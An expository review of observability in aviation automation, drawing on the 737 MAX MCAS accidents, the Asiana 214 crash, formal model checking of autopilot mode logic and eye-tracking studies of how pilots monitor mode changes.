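The two 737 MAX accidents killed 346 people. In both, a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the reading was too high in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal surface of the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

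The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses the preliminary accident reports to describe what the crews faced. As Lion Air flight 610 left the ground at Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, but five seconds later the stabilizer moved nose-down again. They extended the flaps, which stops MCAS from operating, and retracted them almost two minutes later. More than 20 further nose-down movements followed in six minutes. The crew countered them until the last few, which they did not fully reverse.

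The crew could see and feel the nose drop, the controls become heavy and the trim wheel turn, but no display showed why this was happening or that it would happen again. The summary in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes MCAS as undisclosed, so the crew could not have explained the movements from memory either. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on about 80 percent of the MAX fleet. The alerts that did appear concerned airspeed, altitude and an approaching stall.

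The crew therefore had a great deal of data, all of it produced by the same faulty sensor, but did not know the cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement of the stabilizer and respond at once. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots did not have to deal with the shaking column or the disagreeing instruments. The NTSB saw a parallel in Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped that crew identify the blocked airspeed probes.

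A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and cut it off again. They flew the rest of the way trimming by hand. They had found by experiment what to disconnect, but they did not know the cause and so could not report it. The captain told an engineer about the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light. KNKT's summary describes the written defect entry as incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault before the next flight.

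The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, knew more than the crew in the first accident. The FAA had since ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of repeated nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading and instructions to cut off the electric trim. After the second nose-down movement, the Ethiopian pilots discussed the cutoff switches, and the recorded data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and at its high speed the manual trim wheel could not overcome the force of the air on the tail. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots briefly trimmed up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

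By then, the main problem was directability. The pilots had apparently identified the trim system as the source of the trouble, but cutting it off also removed the only practical way to undo what it had done. A display that explained MCAS perfectly would have helped most if it had led them to act earlier, before the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying too fast.

### Patterns across eighteen cases

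Four accidents can show how the displays, the automation's behaviour and the crew's beliefs diverge, but they might be unusual. A 2025 re-analysis by Michael Rayo and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes their method as process tracing centred on the automation. The researchers traced how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation developed and were resolved. An ordinary investigation follows the crew's decisions, so it tends to cover the automation's behaviour only when a pilot reacts to it.

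They reported six main findings:

- Automated systems can interfere with the crew's work and with other automated systems. One system can hide another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft is in a state that is harder to recover from.
- Automatic safeguards can fail. A missed warning delays the diagnosis, and a false one can prompt the wrong action.
- Connections between systems can spread a fault that would otherwise have stayed in one place. They can also turn apparently independent backups into a single point of failure.
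- Diagnosis can become harder as automation becomes more complex, because the cues are ambiguous or too many alerts bury them.
- Crews can struggle to keep track of which system controls what, and changes may be hidden or poorly communicated.
- Misbehaving automation can speed up events, leaving less time for diagnosis than the crew expects.

The researchers also concluded that new demands for observability arise when people monitor automation that is itself monitoring automation. The pilots on Asiana 214, for example, were relying on the 777's autothrottle and also on its wake-up feature, which was supposed to intervene if the autothrottle was not controlling the speed. They needed to know the state of both. Each added safeguard is another system whose limits and current state the supervisor needs to know, and a safeguard that has switched itself off may look the same as one that has detected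 no problem.

The findings describe what automation "can" do, and eighteen selected cases support no more than that. They are close to what Woods and Sarter argued in the 1990s, and Woods presents them in support of that theory, so they are not a severe test of it. But they add detail about how automated systems affect one another, which the early studies of mode confusion largely left out.

A larger study using a different method, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supports the same conclusion. Perez Gago (2025) analysed final investigation reports published worldwide from 2000 to 2024 and judged whether crews had responded appropriately to system failures. Responses to hydraulic and electrical failures had improved since an earlier study covering 1990 to 2000, but responses to failures of the automatic flight systems and of instruments and navigation were poor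 in both periods. Alert messages were associated with better responses to hydraulic and electrical failures but made little difference for the more complex systems. A message that names a failed pump gives the crew most of the information they need, but when a failed sensor feeds several automated functions, the crew must still work out the consequences.

### Design, engineering or human error

Boeing denied that the 777's automation had contributed to the Asiana crash. In a statement quoted by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the company said that the system had been used for over 200 million flight hours and more than 55 million safe landings. Cox also writes that the automation "worked exactly as designed", but he goes on to criticise the manual and the training.

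The system did work as designed, so an engineer need not look for a broken part, but this does not show that the design was good. Van Paassen and colleagues, as summarised by Skraaning and Jamieson, point out that operators care about what automation does for them, so they see any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson agree, and accuse some designers of drawing the system's boundary narrowly so they can claim that the automation "hasn't failed". For MCAS, such a boundary would include the software but exclude the sensor that supplied its data and the pilots who had to stop it.

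The case for human error is strongest for Asiana 214. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. Cox counts 28 seconds between the airspeed falling below its target and the instructor adding thrust. The runway was in full view, and watching the airspeed is among a pilot's most basic duties. The autothrottle's logic did not prevent the pilots from checking the airspeed and pushing the thrust levers forward.

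But many other pilots shared the misunderstanding. Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot who partly dissented from the board's report, listed some of them. An FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed in 2010 when a Boeing 787, which has essentially the same autothrottle logic, did not maintain its speed in HOLD. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals but not to the 777's. An instructor at Asiana had seen the same behaviour three times and taught his students that it was an "anomaly", although the autothrottle was designed to work that way. Investigators also described the scenario to other Asiana instructors, who had plenty of time to think. Some answered correctly, but one predicted that the autothrottle would stay in its speed mode and another did not know.

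When competent people make the same mistake without any pressure, blaming the individual pilot explains little. The NTSB seems to have accepted this in part, since it named the system's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors. In *Safety Recommendation A-14-37 through -51* (2014), it asked the FAA for better training, a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, and low-energy alerts suited to each phase of flight. Asiana, which like Boeing had an obvious interest in where the blame fell, had gone further. AINonline's *Asiana Critical Boeing 777s Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that the airline blamed inconsistent autothrottle logic for disabling the low-speed protection.

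The most persuasive rival explanation for the 737 MAX accidents is bad engineering. A powerful function depended on a single sensor, although engineers have long known how to compare sensors and reject a false reading. Such a comparison probably would have prevented both accidents without any change to the displays. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, reports that Indonesia's investigators found shortcomings in design and certification, as well as maintenance issues and pilot errors.

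Fixing the sensor logic was the right first remedy, and better observability would have been a poor substitute for it. But designers cannot anticipate every false input, and Boeing already relied on pilots in its safety case for MCAS to recognise a malfunction and stop it. Designers who rely on supervisors in this way also need to make malfunctions visible to them.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. It affects accident analysis because the analyst always knows the outcome. The word "HOLD" is easy to spot on a diagram of the 777's display when an arrow points to it, but the Asiana pilots had to notice it without one. An analyst of the Lion Air crash knows to watch the stabilizer trim, while the crew had a shaking control column, instruments that disagreed, and no reason to suspect a function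 they had never heard of.

The side-by-side method can make the bias worse, because the analyst chooses the moments that turned out to matter. Recording everything else that was on the displays and in the crew's conversation helps correct for this. The analyst can also show the same displays, up to a certain moment, to pilots who do not know the outcome, and ask what they think the automation is doing. If they make the crew's mistake, that is better evidence of a design problem than any argument about what the crew should have seen.

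Survivors know the outcome too, and their memories can be wrong. The lights beside the San Francisco runway would have shown that the aircraft was slightly above its proper path at 500 feet. The pilot flying and the instructor remembered lights showing it slightly low, and the observer remembered it being exactly on the path. The recorder also contradicted what both pilots said about the flight director switches. None of them was necessarily lying, but these discrepancies are a good reason to give recordings more weight than interviews, and to state which of the two supports each claim about what the crew believed.

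An analyst can also overcorrect, because almost any action can be given a design reason. A reconstruction that makes every decision look sensible doesn't test anything. The Asiana crew's belief about the autothrottle was understandable, but their decision to continue an approach that their airline's rules required them to abandon is harder to explain by the display.

### What accident files leave out

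Accident files record misunderstandings that led to disaster, but not the flights on which the same misunderstanding did no harm or the crew noticed and corrected it. The Asiana instructor's three encounters with the autothrottle entered an accident file only because one of his students later crashed. The Lion Air flight that landed safely is well documented only because the next one crashed. The NTSB cites industry statistics that crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to a landing, so a decision that looks reckless in an accident report is common on flights that end normally.

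Analysts cannot work out how often observability fails from accidents alone, because they would also need to know how often crews were in the same situation, how often they misread it and how often they recovered. Boeing's 55 million safe landings show that disasters were very rare, but they do not supply these numbers. A pilot who misunderstands HOLD will still land safely as long as the misunderstanding never matters or someone watches the airspeed. A long safety record is therefore weak evidence that a display is easy to understand.

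Less serious events are more numerous, but pilots can report only the ones they notice. Gawron quotes a 1996 review by an FAA team that identified lack of mode awareness as a factor in 6 percent of the reports it examined. The team had expected a higher figure and suspected that pilots under-reported the problem because they did not always notice it.

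## Checking by calculation whether a display can answer the questions

Before any operator sees the system, a designer can work out whether the display holds enough information to answer the supervisor's questions. This check can find some of the faults that make a display misleading, which surveys and accident files reveal only after people have used it. Training and attention cannot make up for missing information. Even when a display passes the check, operators may overlook or misread the information, so passing shows only that good observability is possible.

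### The condition

The designer first lists the automation's states. A state includes the active mode and anything else that affects what the system will do, such as an altitude stored in memory. The designer then lists the events that can change the state, including button presses and events the supervisor doesn't trigger, such as the aircraft nearing its target altitude. A transition rule gives the next state for every combination of state and event. The display is a function that maps each state to what the supervisor sees.

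Many states usually share one display, because a screen that showed every internal variable would be unreadable. Two reachable states can safely share a display only if they call for the same action and every event that matters to the supervisor leads from both to states that also share a display with each other.

In symbols, let h(s) be the display in state s, a(s) the action that the state calls for, and δ(s, e) the state that follows after event e. Then for any two reachable states p and q:

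If h(p) = h(q), then a(p) = a(q), and h(δ(p, e)) = h(δ(q, e)) for every relevant event e that can happen in both.

Although the condition is stated for a single event, it also covers longer sequences, because two states that still look alike after the first event must meet it again for the second. The requirement about actions is essential because a blank screen would satisfy all the others.

The closest published definition is in *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*, by Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin. They call two modes "compatible" if their outputs match and every event possible in both leads to modes whose outputs also match. The definition does not mention actions. It comes from research, begun in the late 1950s, on simplifying state machines.

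Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, start from the premise that an operator can tell two situations apart only if something the operator can see differs between them. For example, while the warning light for low brake fluid is off, a driver cannot tell whether the fluid is leaking. The same display can cover both situations if a slow leak needs no action until the light comes on, but not if the driver ought to stop at once.

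The condition tests whether a display can answer "what is it doing?" and "what will it do next?" To test "why did it do that?", the designer has to make the cause part of the state. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, Level Change mode would become two states, one that the pilot selected and one that the autopilot entered because the engines could not sustain the climb. Reselecting Vertical Speed alone is likely to fail in the second state, so the pilot needs to act differently in the two states, and the display should distinguish them.

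### An invented example

In this invented example, an autopilot climbs to an altitude the pilot sets with a knob. Near that altitude, it enters a capture phase, which eases the aircraft into level flight. Turning the knob early in the capture sets a new target, but turning it late in the capture cancels the capture and leaves the aircraft climbing with no target until the pilot presses a level-off button. For simplicity, the example assumes that the pilot only turns the knob to a higher altitude.

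| State | Display | Turning the knob leads to | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Climbing to a target | CLIMB | State 1, with the new target | None |
| 2. Early capture | ALTITUDE CAPTURE | State 1, with the new target | None |
| 3. Late capture | ALTITUDE CAPTURE | State 4 | None |
| 4. Climbing with no target | CLIMB | State 4 | Press the level-off button |
| 5. Level flight | LEVEL | State 5 | None |

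The aircraft also moves by itself from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 5. Each of these changes can happen in only one state, so there is nothing to compare. The level-off button leads to state 5 from any state.

Only two pairs of states share a label. The display shows "ALTITUDE CAPTURE" in states 2 and 3, and "CLIMB" in states 1 and 4. Turning the knob leads from state 2 to state 1 and from state 3 to state 4, so the label is still the same in both cases. In state 1 the pilot can leave the autopilot alone, but in state 4 the aircraft will fly through its assigned altitude unless the pilot intervenes. The pilot can't tell from the display that the aircraft is in state 4 until it approaches the new altitude and the label stays at "CLIMB".

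The obvious repair is to relabel state 4 "CLIMB, NO TARGET". The designer then has to repeat the check, because the new label affects the other pair, states 2 and 3. These still look alike, but turning the knob now leads to "CLIMB" from one and "CLIMB, NO TARGET" from the other. The pilot can see the result after turning the knob but cannot predict it. Relabelling state 3 "CAPTURE LOCKED" removes this conflict too. All five states now look different, and the display passes.

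The designer could also change the automation so that turning the knob always sets a new target. State 3 then leads to state 1, just as state 2 does, and the aircraft can never reach state 4, so the original three labels are enough. This repair is better because the pilot has fewer labels to read and no exception to remember.

### A real autopilot that fails the check

In 2000, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published an analysis of much the same fault in an autopilot on one of the most widely used airliners. The computer scientist John Rushby works through their analysis with specific altitudes in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001).

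A pilot selects Vertical Speed mode with a climb of 2,000 feet per minute and sets the altitude dial to 27,000 feet. At 25,000 feet, the autopilot switches itself to Capture mode to prepare to level off. As the aircraft passes 26,000 feet, the pilot turns the dial to a different altitude.

| New altitude on the dial | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Keeps climbing and levels off there |
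| 26,500 feet | Keeps climbing and levels off there |
| 25,500 feet | Reverses, descends and levels off there |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

The last two results differ because the autopilot stores the altitude at which it entered Capture mode, here 25,000 feet. While climbing, the autopilot will fly to any new altitude above the stored one. If the new altitude is below the stored one, it goes back to Vertical Speed mode and keeps climbing with no limit. The stored altitude does not appear on any display.

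We can apply the condition to two hypothetical aircraft climbing through 26,000 feet in Capture mode with identical displays. One entered the mode at 25,000 feet and the other at 25,800. Both pilots then dial in 25,500 feet. The first aircraft descends to that altitude and levels off, while the second keeps climbing.

A crew met this fault in 1989 while climbing to 27,000 feet. They had just passed 26,500 when air traffic control told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in Capture mode when the first officer dialled in the new altitude. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too gently for either pilot to notice, and no altitude warning sounded. They found out at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude.

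In their report, the crew called this a design flaw and proposed that the computer should never take the aircraft above the last assigned altitude after a pilot selects a lower one. Rushby agrees about the flaw but thinks this remedy would still leave pilots without a simple and accurate way to predict what the autopilot will do. He suggests a light beside the altitude window that comes on whenever the aircraft is going to level off at the selected altitude. A more radical option is to have the autopilot switch from Capture to Change Level when the pilot turns the dial. Change Level is a mode that always flies to the altitude on the dial.

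These two remedies are not equal under the condition above. With the light, a pilot who turns the dial can see at once whether the aircraft will level off, but can't tell beforehand. With the switch to Change Level, the stored altitude no longer affects the result, so the pilot doesn't need to know it.

### Comparing the automation with a mental model

Automation can surprise pilots who misunderstand how it works, even when the display contains the right information. Rushby's method tests for this by describing the automation and the pilot's mental model as two state machines. A program called a model checker works through every sequence of events, updating both machines, and stops when their states don't match. It then prints the sequence that led to the mismatch for the designer to study.

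For the Capture problem, Rushby reduced altitude to eleven levels and compared the autopilot with the simple belief that in Capture mode the aircraft always goes to the altitude on the dial. This belief is natural because it is usually true. The program, Murφ, explored a few hundred states in a fraction of a second and found the unlimited climb.

He then replaced this belief with the account in the training manual. The manual indicated that turning the dial in Capture mode returns the autopilot to Vertical Speed mode, where a climbing aircraft normally levels off only if the new altitude is above it. This model also failed, but in the opposite direction. A pilot who believed it would expect an unlimited climb after dialling in 25,500 feet, but the aircraft would descend and level off.

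Rushby also showed that no compromise between the two beliefs can work, because any accurate model must include the stored altitude, which the pilot does not have. In theory, a pilot could write down the altimeter reading when the label changes to Capture, but Rushby rightly dismisses this as no way to fly an aircraft. The argument rules out training as a remedy, which would be hard to show with a survey or an accident report.

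The same method can test a proposed repair. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), Rushby applied it to an event from a NASA simulator study. An MD-88 crew received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched itself to capture mode. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel, which cancelled the capture. As they passed 5,000 feet, climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute, the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off about 500 feet too high.

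The level-off had armed, but entering capture mode disarmed it. The display did show this, by blanking the part of the mode annunciator that had read "ALT". Rushby compared the autopilot with a pilot who believes that the level-off, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it. Murφ found the mismatch in 0.24 seconds.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found this fault by examining a written specification by hand, and proposed a repair. When Rushby put the repair into his model, the program found a new surprise in which pressing the altitude-hold button disarmed the levelling-off function. He undid that part of the repair, and the program found another surprise. If the pilot pressed the arming button again to cancel after the capture had begun, the aircraft levelled off anyway. The two machines agreed in every state only after he made the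 autopilot ignore the arming button during a capture. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, and the program could show what they were. Rushby notes that he did not know how closely his model matched the real MD-88.

He also added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether the function was armed could flip at any moment, and this produced many mismatches. He then added a light showing whether the function was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action, though it could still be wrong in between. This method is useful for finding out what a display could contribute, but the result assumes the pilot always looks at the light.

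More recently, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied model checking to cars in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looking for two kinds of ambiguity. They found 23 transitions where the specification left the system's behaviour open, so that two cars built to it could act differently, and traced these to three ambiguities. They also found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for communicating the system's state to the driver. These are counts of places where confusion could arise, not of how often drivers would be confused.

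### Observability in control theory

Control engineers call a system observable if its complete state can be reconstructed from its outputs over time. Linear systems have a standard test for this. The state is a list of n numbers, x. A matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, so that its rate of change is Ax, and a matrix C determines what the display shows, Cx. The test stacks the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The complete state can be recovered if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. Each multiplication by A gives a further rate of change of the displayed values, which an observer could work out by watching them over time.

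Let the state be an aircraft's altitude and vertical speed, so n is 2. The rate of change of altitude is the vertical speed, and the vertical speed stays constant unless someone commands a change. The rows of A are therefore (0, 1) and (0, 0).

| Display | C | CA | Rank | What an observer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | Altitude and vertical speed |
| Vertical speed only | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | Vertical speed |

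Someone watching the altimeter can work out the vertical speed from how fast the reading changes, but someone who sees only that the aircraft is climbing steadily at 1,000 feet per minute cannot tell whether it is at 5,000 feet or 20,000.

A display can pass the rank test and still do badly by Woods and Sarter's definition of observability, because the test checks only whether an answer can be calculated from the display, while their definition concerns how much work that takes. An airliner with an altimeter would pass the test without a vertical speed indicator, for example, but pilots have one because estimating a rate from changing digits takes time and attention.

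Some displays also let an observer identify the state only after a long series of events, which is little help to a pilot who has to act now. Oishi and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard for interfaces, "immediate observability", which requires that the user be able to identify the current state from the present display and either the last event or the next one. In their four-state example, an observer can eventually reconstruct everything that happened, but at one point cannot tell which of two states the system is in until another event occurs.

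### Choosing what to display

Unlike control engineers, interface researchers do not insist that the user can recover the full state. A pilot delegates work to an autopilot partly to avoid keeping track of every control surface and internal variable. Heymann and Degani developed a method for removing unnecessary distinctions by merging states that respond in the same way to every sequence of inputs. Oishi and colleagues start from a simplified machine of this kind and look for the smallest set of outputs that still identifies each of its states.

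Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, study systems with continuous quantities. They treat choosing which variables to display as sensor selection, the engineering problem of deciding which measurements to take. They look for the fewest variables that let the user work out the quantities relevant to the task and how they are changing. Their method also requires the display to show more of the state when the user trusts the automation less.

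They illustrate this with a robot that moves along a line and carries a camera. Its state consists of position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading, and the user has to keep the velocity above a minimum. Of the 15 possible combinations of these four readings, 12 are sufficient for this task. Position alone is enough, because its rate of change is the velocity. Acceleration alone is not enough, because the user would also need to know the starting velocity. The camera heading is irrelevant to the task, so omitting it from the display fails the full-state test but doesn't disadvantage the user.

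Vinod and colleagues then applied the method to a standard model of a power grid, with 54 generators and 108 state variables. The operator had to maintain the flow of power to one point in the network. In normal operation, an operator with high trust in the automation needed readings from 17 generators, one with moderate trust needed 22, and one with no trust needed all 54. When every second generator was out of action, they needed readings from 15, 17 and 28 respectively.

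The method reduced the number of readings from 17 to 15 by leaving out two generators that mattered to the task, since their readings could be derived from the others. This relies on an explicit assumption that the user can reconstruct the displayed quantities, their rates of change and any weighted sums of these. A grid operator in an emergency probably cannot do that, although a computer easily can, so a designer would do better to show the two missing readings. The method is more useful for finding information that a display lacks than for justifying the removal of something operators use.

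### Limits of the calculation

Rushby wrote in 2002 that tools of this kind routinely examined tens of millions of states. But each additional variable at least doubles the number of states, so twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million combinations and thirty give about a billion. Analysts therefore simplify their models. To study how an autopilot levels off, for example, they may need to record only whether the aircraft is near its target altitude, not its exact altitude. *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) presents a way to simplify models of interfaces to systems that combine discrete modes with continuous motion.

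Some simplifications are safer than others. Rushby left out physical constraints, so his model allowed impossible sequences such as reaching an altitude before approaching it. This can produce false alarms but cannot hide a real mismatch, because the model still includes everything the aircraft can do. Leaving out a variable that affects the automation's behaviour is dangerous because it can hide a real mismatch. For example, an analyst who omitted the stored altitude from the Capture model would have found nothing wrong with the autopilot.

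Analysts can easily omit sensor failures in this way. Moses and Shamo point out that if a brake-fluid light may itself be broken, a driver who sees no light cannot tell whether the fluid is sufficient or dangerously low. The 737 MAX accidents involved a similar ambiguity, since a false angle-of-attack reading could set off the same warnings and nose-down movements as a true one. A check would reveal such an ambiguity only if the analyst had included the failed sensor among the possible states.

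The analyst also needs a written specification of how the automation behaves. Conventional software usually has one, although Byrnes and Sturton found that it may be incomplete. Systems that learn their behaviour from data have no readable set of modes and transition rules, so the analyst cannot apply the method to them directly.

No one can read a pilot's mental model directly either, so the analyst has to propose one, drawing on training manuals, interviews and past incidents. The program can therefore test only beliefs that somebody has thought of. In simulator trials, real pilots bring beliefs that no analyst anticipated, but a trial covers only a small fraction of the possible situations. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with computer simulation of the people and systems involved, to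 find such problems early in design.

Finally, these methods assume that the user sees the display and understands it. Moses and Shamo state this assumption explicitly, and Rushby acknowledges that his approach does not address excessive demands on attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model. The display of the Boeing 777 in the Asiana accident would probably have passed a check, because "HOLD" had its own label. Comparing the automation with a mental model might have exposed the pilot's mistaken belief about the autothrottle, if an analyst had thought to include that belief in the model. But no calculation of this kind could have predicted that three pilots would overlook the label.

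## Making changes of mode noticeable

In 2007 a Boeing 737-700 was climbing and turning towards an assigned heading when it hit turbulence from the aircraft ahead. The jolt switched its lateral mode from heading select, which ends the turn at the heading set on the panel, to control wheel steering, which in a turn holds the bank. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft had strayed about 70 degrees by the time air traffic control corrected them. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, reprints the captain's report to NASA. The mode annunciator already shows changes like this one, so designers need to find ways to make pilots notice them.

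### Reading the mode annunciator

The mode annunciator is at the top of the primary flight display, the main screen in front of each pilot. It has columns for engine thrust, lateral path and vertical path. In a typical layout, active modes appear in green on the top line, with armed (waiting) modes in white below. Boeing researchers quoted by Rosenkrans count about 25 modes on a typical airliner. When an armed mode becomes active, FAA guidance recommends a brief extra signal, such as a box or flashing for about ten seconds.

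A pilot often has to combine several labels to answer one question. Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, set out the steps for finding out what is controlling a Boeing 777's airspeed:

1. Read the autothrottle label.
2. Decide whether it means that the autothrottle is controlling speed. With "HOLD" or "THR", the autothrottle is on but is not doing so.
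3. If it is not, read the vertical mode.
4. Decide whether this is one of the modes that control speed by raising and lowering the nose.
5. Check that the autopilot is on, since otherwise the pilot has to do this by hand.

The airspeed itself is on another part of the screen, which goes against the design principle that information people must combine should be close together. Glancing at the airspeed takes much less effort than these five steps and is usually enough to tell whether anything is wrong, though it was not when the Asiana crew reached 500 feet.

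### What eye trackers show

Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reviewed twenty studies of pilots' eye movements, five of which examined how pilots monitor automation. Pilots mostly watched the aircraft's behavior, such as its airspeed and altitude, rather than the mode labels on the annunciator. In Huettig and colleagues' 1999 experiments in an Airbus A340 simulator, the pilot flying looked at the annunciator 4.7 percent of the time. Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what they remembered. The pilots recalled altitude, airspeed and position well, and knew whether a mode was on, but often could not say which one.

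Crews in a study by Dill and Young (2015) looked at the annunciator much more, with at least one of the two pilots looking at it for about 12 percent of the flight. These crews were flying approaches with bad weather, equipment failures and unexpected clearances, which may have given them more reason to check.

Pilots can monitor the mode annunciator adequately while spending little time looking at it, because a label takes a fraction of a second to read and they need the other instruments to fly. Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, recorded 36 pilots flying simulated low-visibility approaches in a light aircraft and found that even looking out of the window was less common in successful approaches. A better measure than viewing time is whether pilots look at the annunciator after a mode change.

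Björklund and colleagues (2006) measured how soon twelve professional pilots looked at mode changes on simulated Boeing 737 flights from Amsterdam to London. Of the 418 changes, the pilots looked at 47 percent within ten seconds and another 13 percent in the next ten. They never looked at the other 40 percent. A ten-second highlight would therefore have disappeared before the pilots looked at more than half of the changes. Surprisingly, pilots were about as likely to check changes the automation made as changes they made themselves.

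Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. Hemant Bhana surveyed pilots at one American airline (AeroSafety World, 2010), and 76 percent said they deliberately checked the mode at least 86 percent of the time during manoeuvres such as starting a descent. Only 20 percent said the same about checking it after an interruption. The airline's manual emphasised the first check in bold type but contained little about the second. Bhana concludes that clear written procedures improve monitoring, but pilots may also have been reporting what they knew the manual required.

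### The Boeing 747-400 study

Pilots can look at a label without understanding it. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested both looking and understanding in a 2007 study, *Pilots' monitoring strategies and performance on automated flight decks*. In *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew the Boeing 747-400, each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. An experimenter acted as the second pilot. Afterwards, the researchers tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

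The pilots spent 31 percent of the time looking at the primary flight display and 25 percent looking at the map. They looked at the annunciator, which is part of the primary flight display, only 2.5 percent of the time. Their glances at it averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other readings on the same screen.

Three times during the flight, the experimenters replaced a label on the annunciator with one that made no sense in that phase of flight. Each time, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the false label. Only one pilot noticed that a label was wrong, and only once. The test was harsh because the false labels did not change what the aircraft did, so a pilot watching the airspeed and altitude still understood the flight correctly.

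Mumaw and Billman describe another event in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. The 20 pilots had to enter a new cruise altitude, which switched the vertical mode to "VNAV ALT". In this mode, the aircraft does not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Only 4 of the pilots restored the correct mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the "VNAV ALT" label and done nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand the cause.

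A more conspicuous signal might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked at the label. The nine who did look needed a display that made it clear the aircraft was not going to descend.

### What a miss rate means over a whole flight

Boeing found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of highlighted mode changes. Most changes are expected and harmless, but a pilot with this miss rate is very unlikely to notice every change in a long series. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of noticing all of ten changes is about 3 percent at a miss rate of 30 percent, about 1 percent at 35 percent (0.65 to the tenth power), and 0.6 percent at 40 percent. Björklund's flights averaged about 35 mode changes each, so a pilot who missed 35 percent of them would miss about twelve per flight.

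Misses are probably not independent, because pilots miss more mode changes when they are busy. A pilot on a quiet flight therefore has a better chance of noticing every change than this calculation suggests. But the misses are concentrated in busy periods, such as during a late runway change, when being wrong about the mode is more dangerous.

A second pilot helps, but both pilots can still miss the same mode change. In Björklund's study, the pilot flying looked at 56 percent of the changes and the other pilot at 65 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 15 percent of changes. The true figure may be higher, since the same radio call or problem can distract both pilots at once.

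Rosenkrans cites a 1995 simulator experiment that shows how serious a missed mode change can be. Researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and the annunciator showed each one normally. Eleven of the twelve pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

Pilots will miss some mode changes even with a much better signal. A display should therefore also make the current mode easy to read and keep a short record of recent changes.

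### Why a highlighted change goes unseen

People can read small text only at the centre of their gaze, but elsewhere in the visual field they are good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. A box that suddenly appears around a label should therefore attract the eye, though the airspeed and altitude scales on the same screen are also moving, often in similar colours. In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter describes an experiment with Orr and Nikolic in which people detected significantly fewer signals against a moving background of similar colour. This effect may explain part of the trouble with Boeing's green box.

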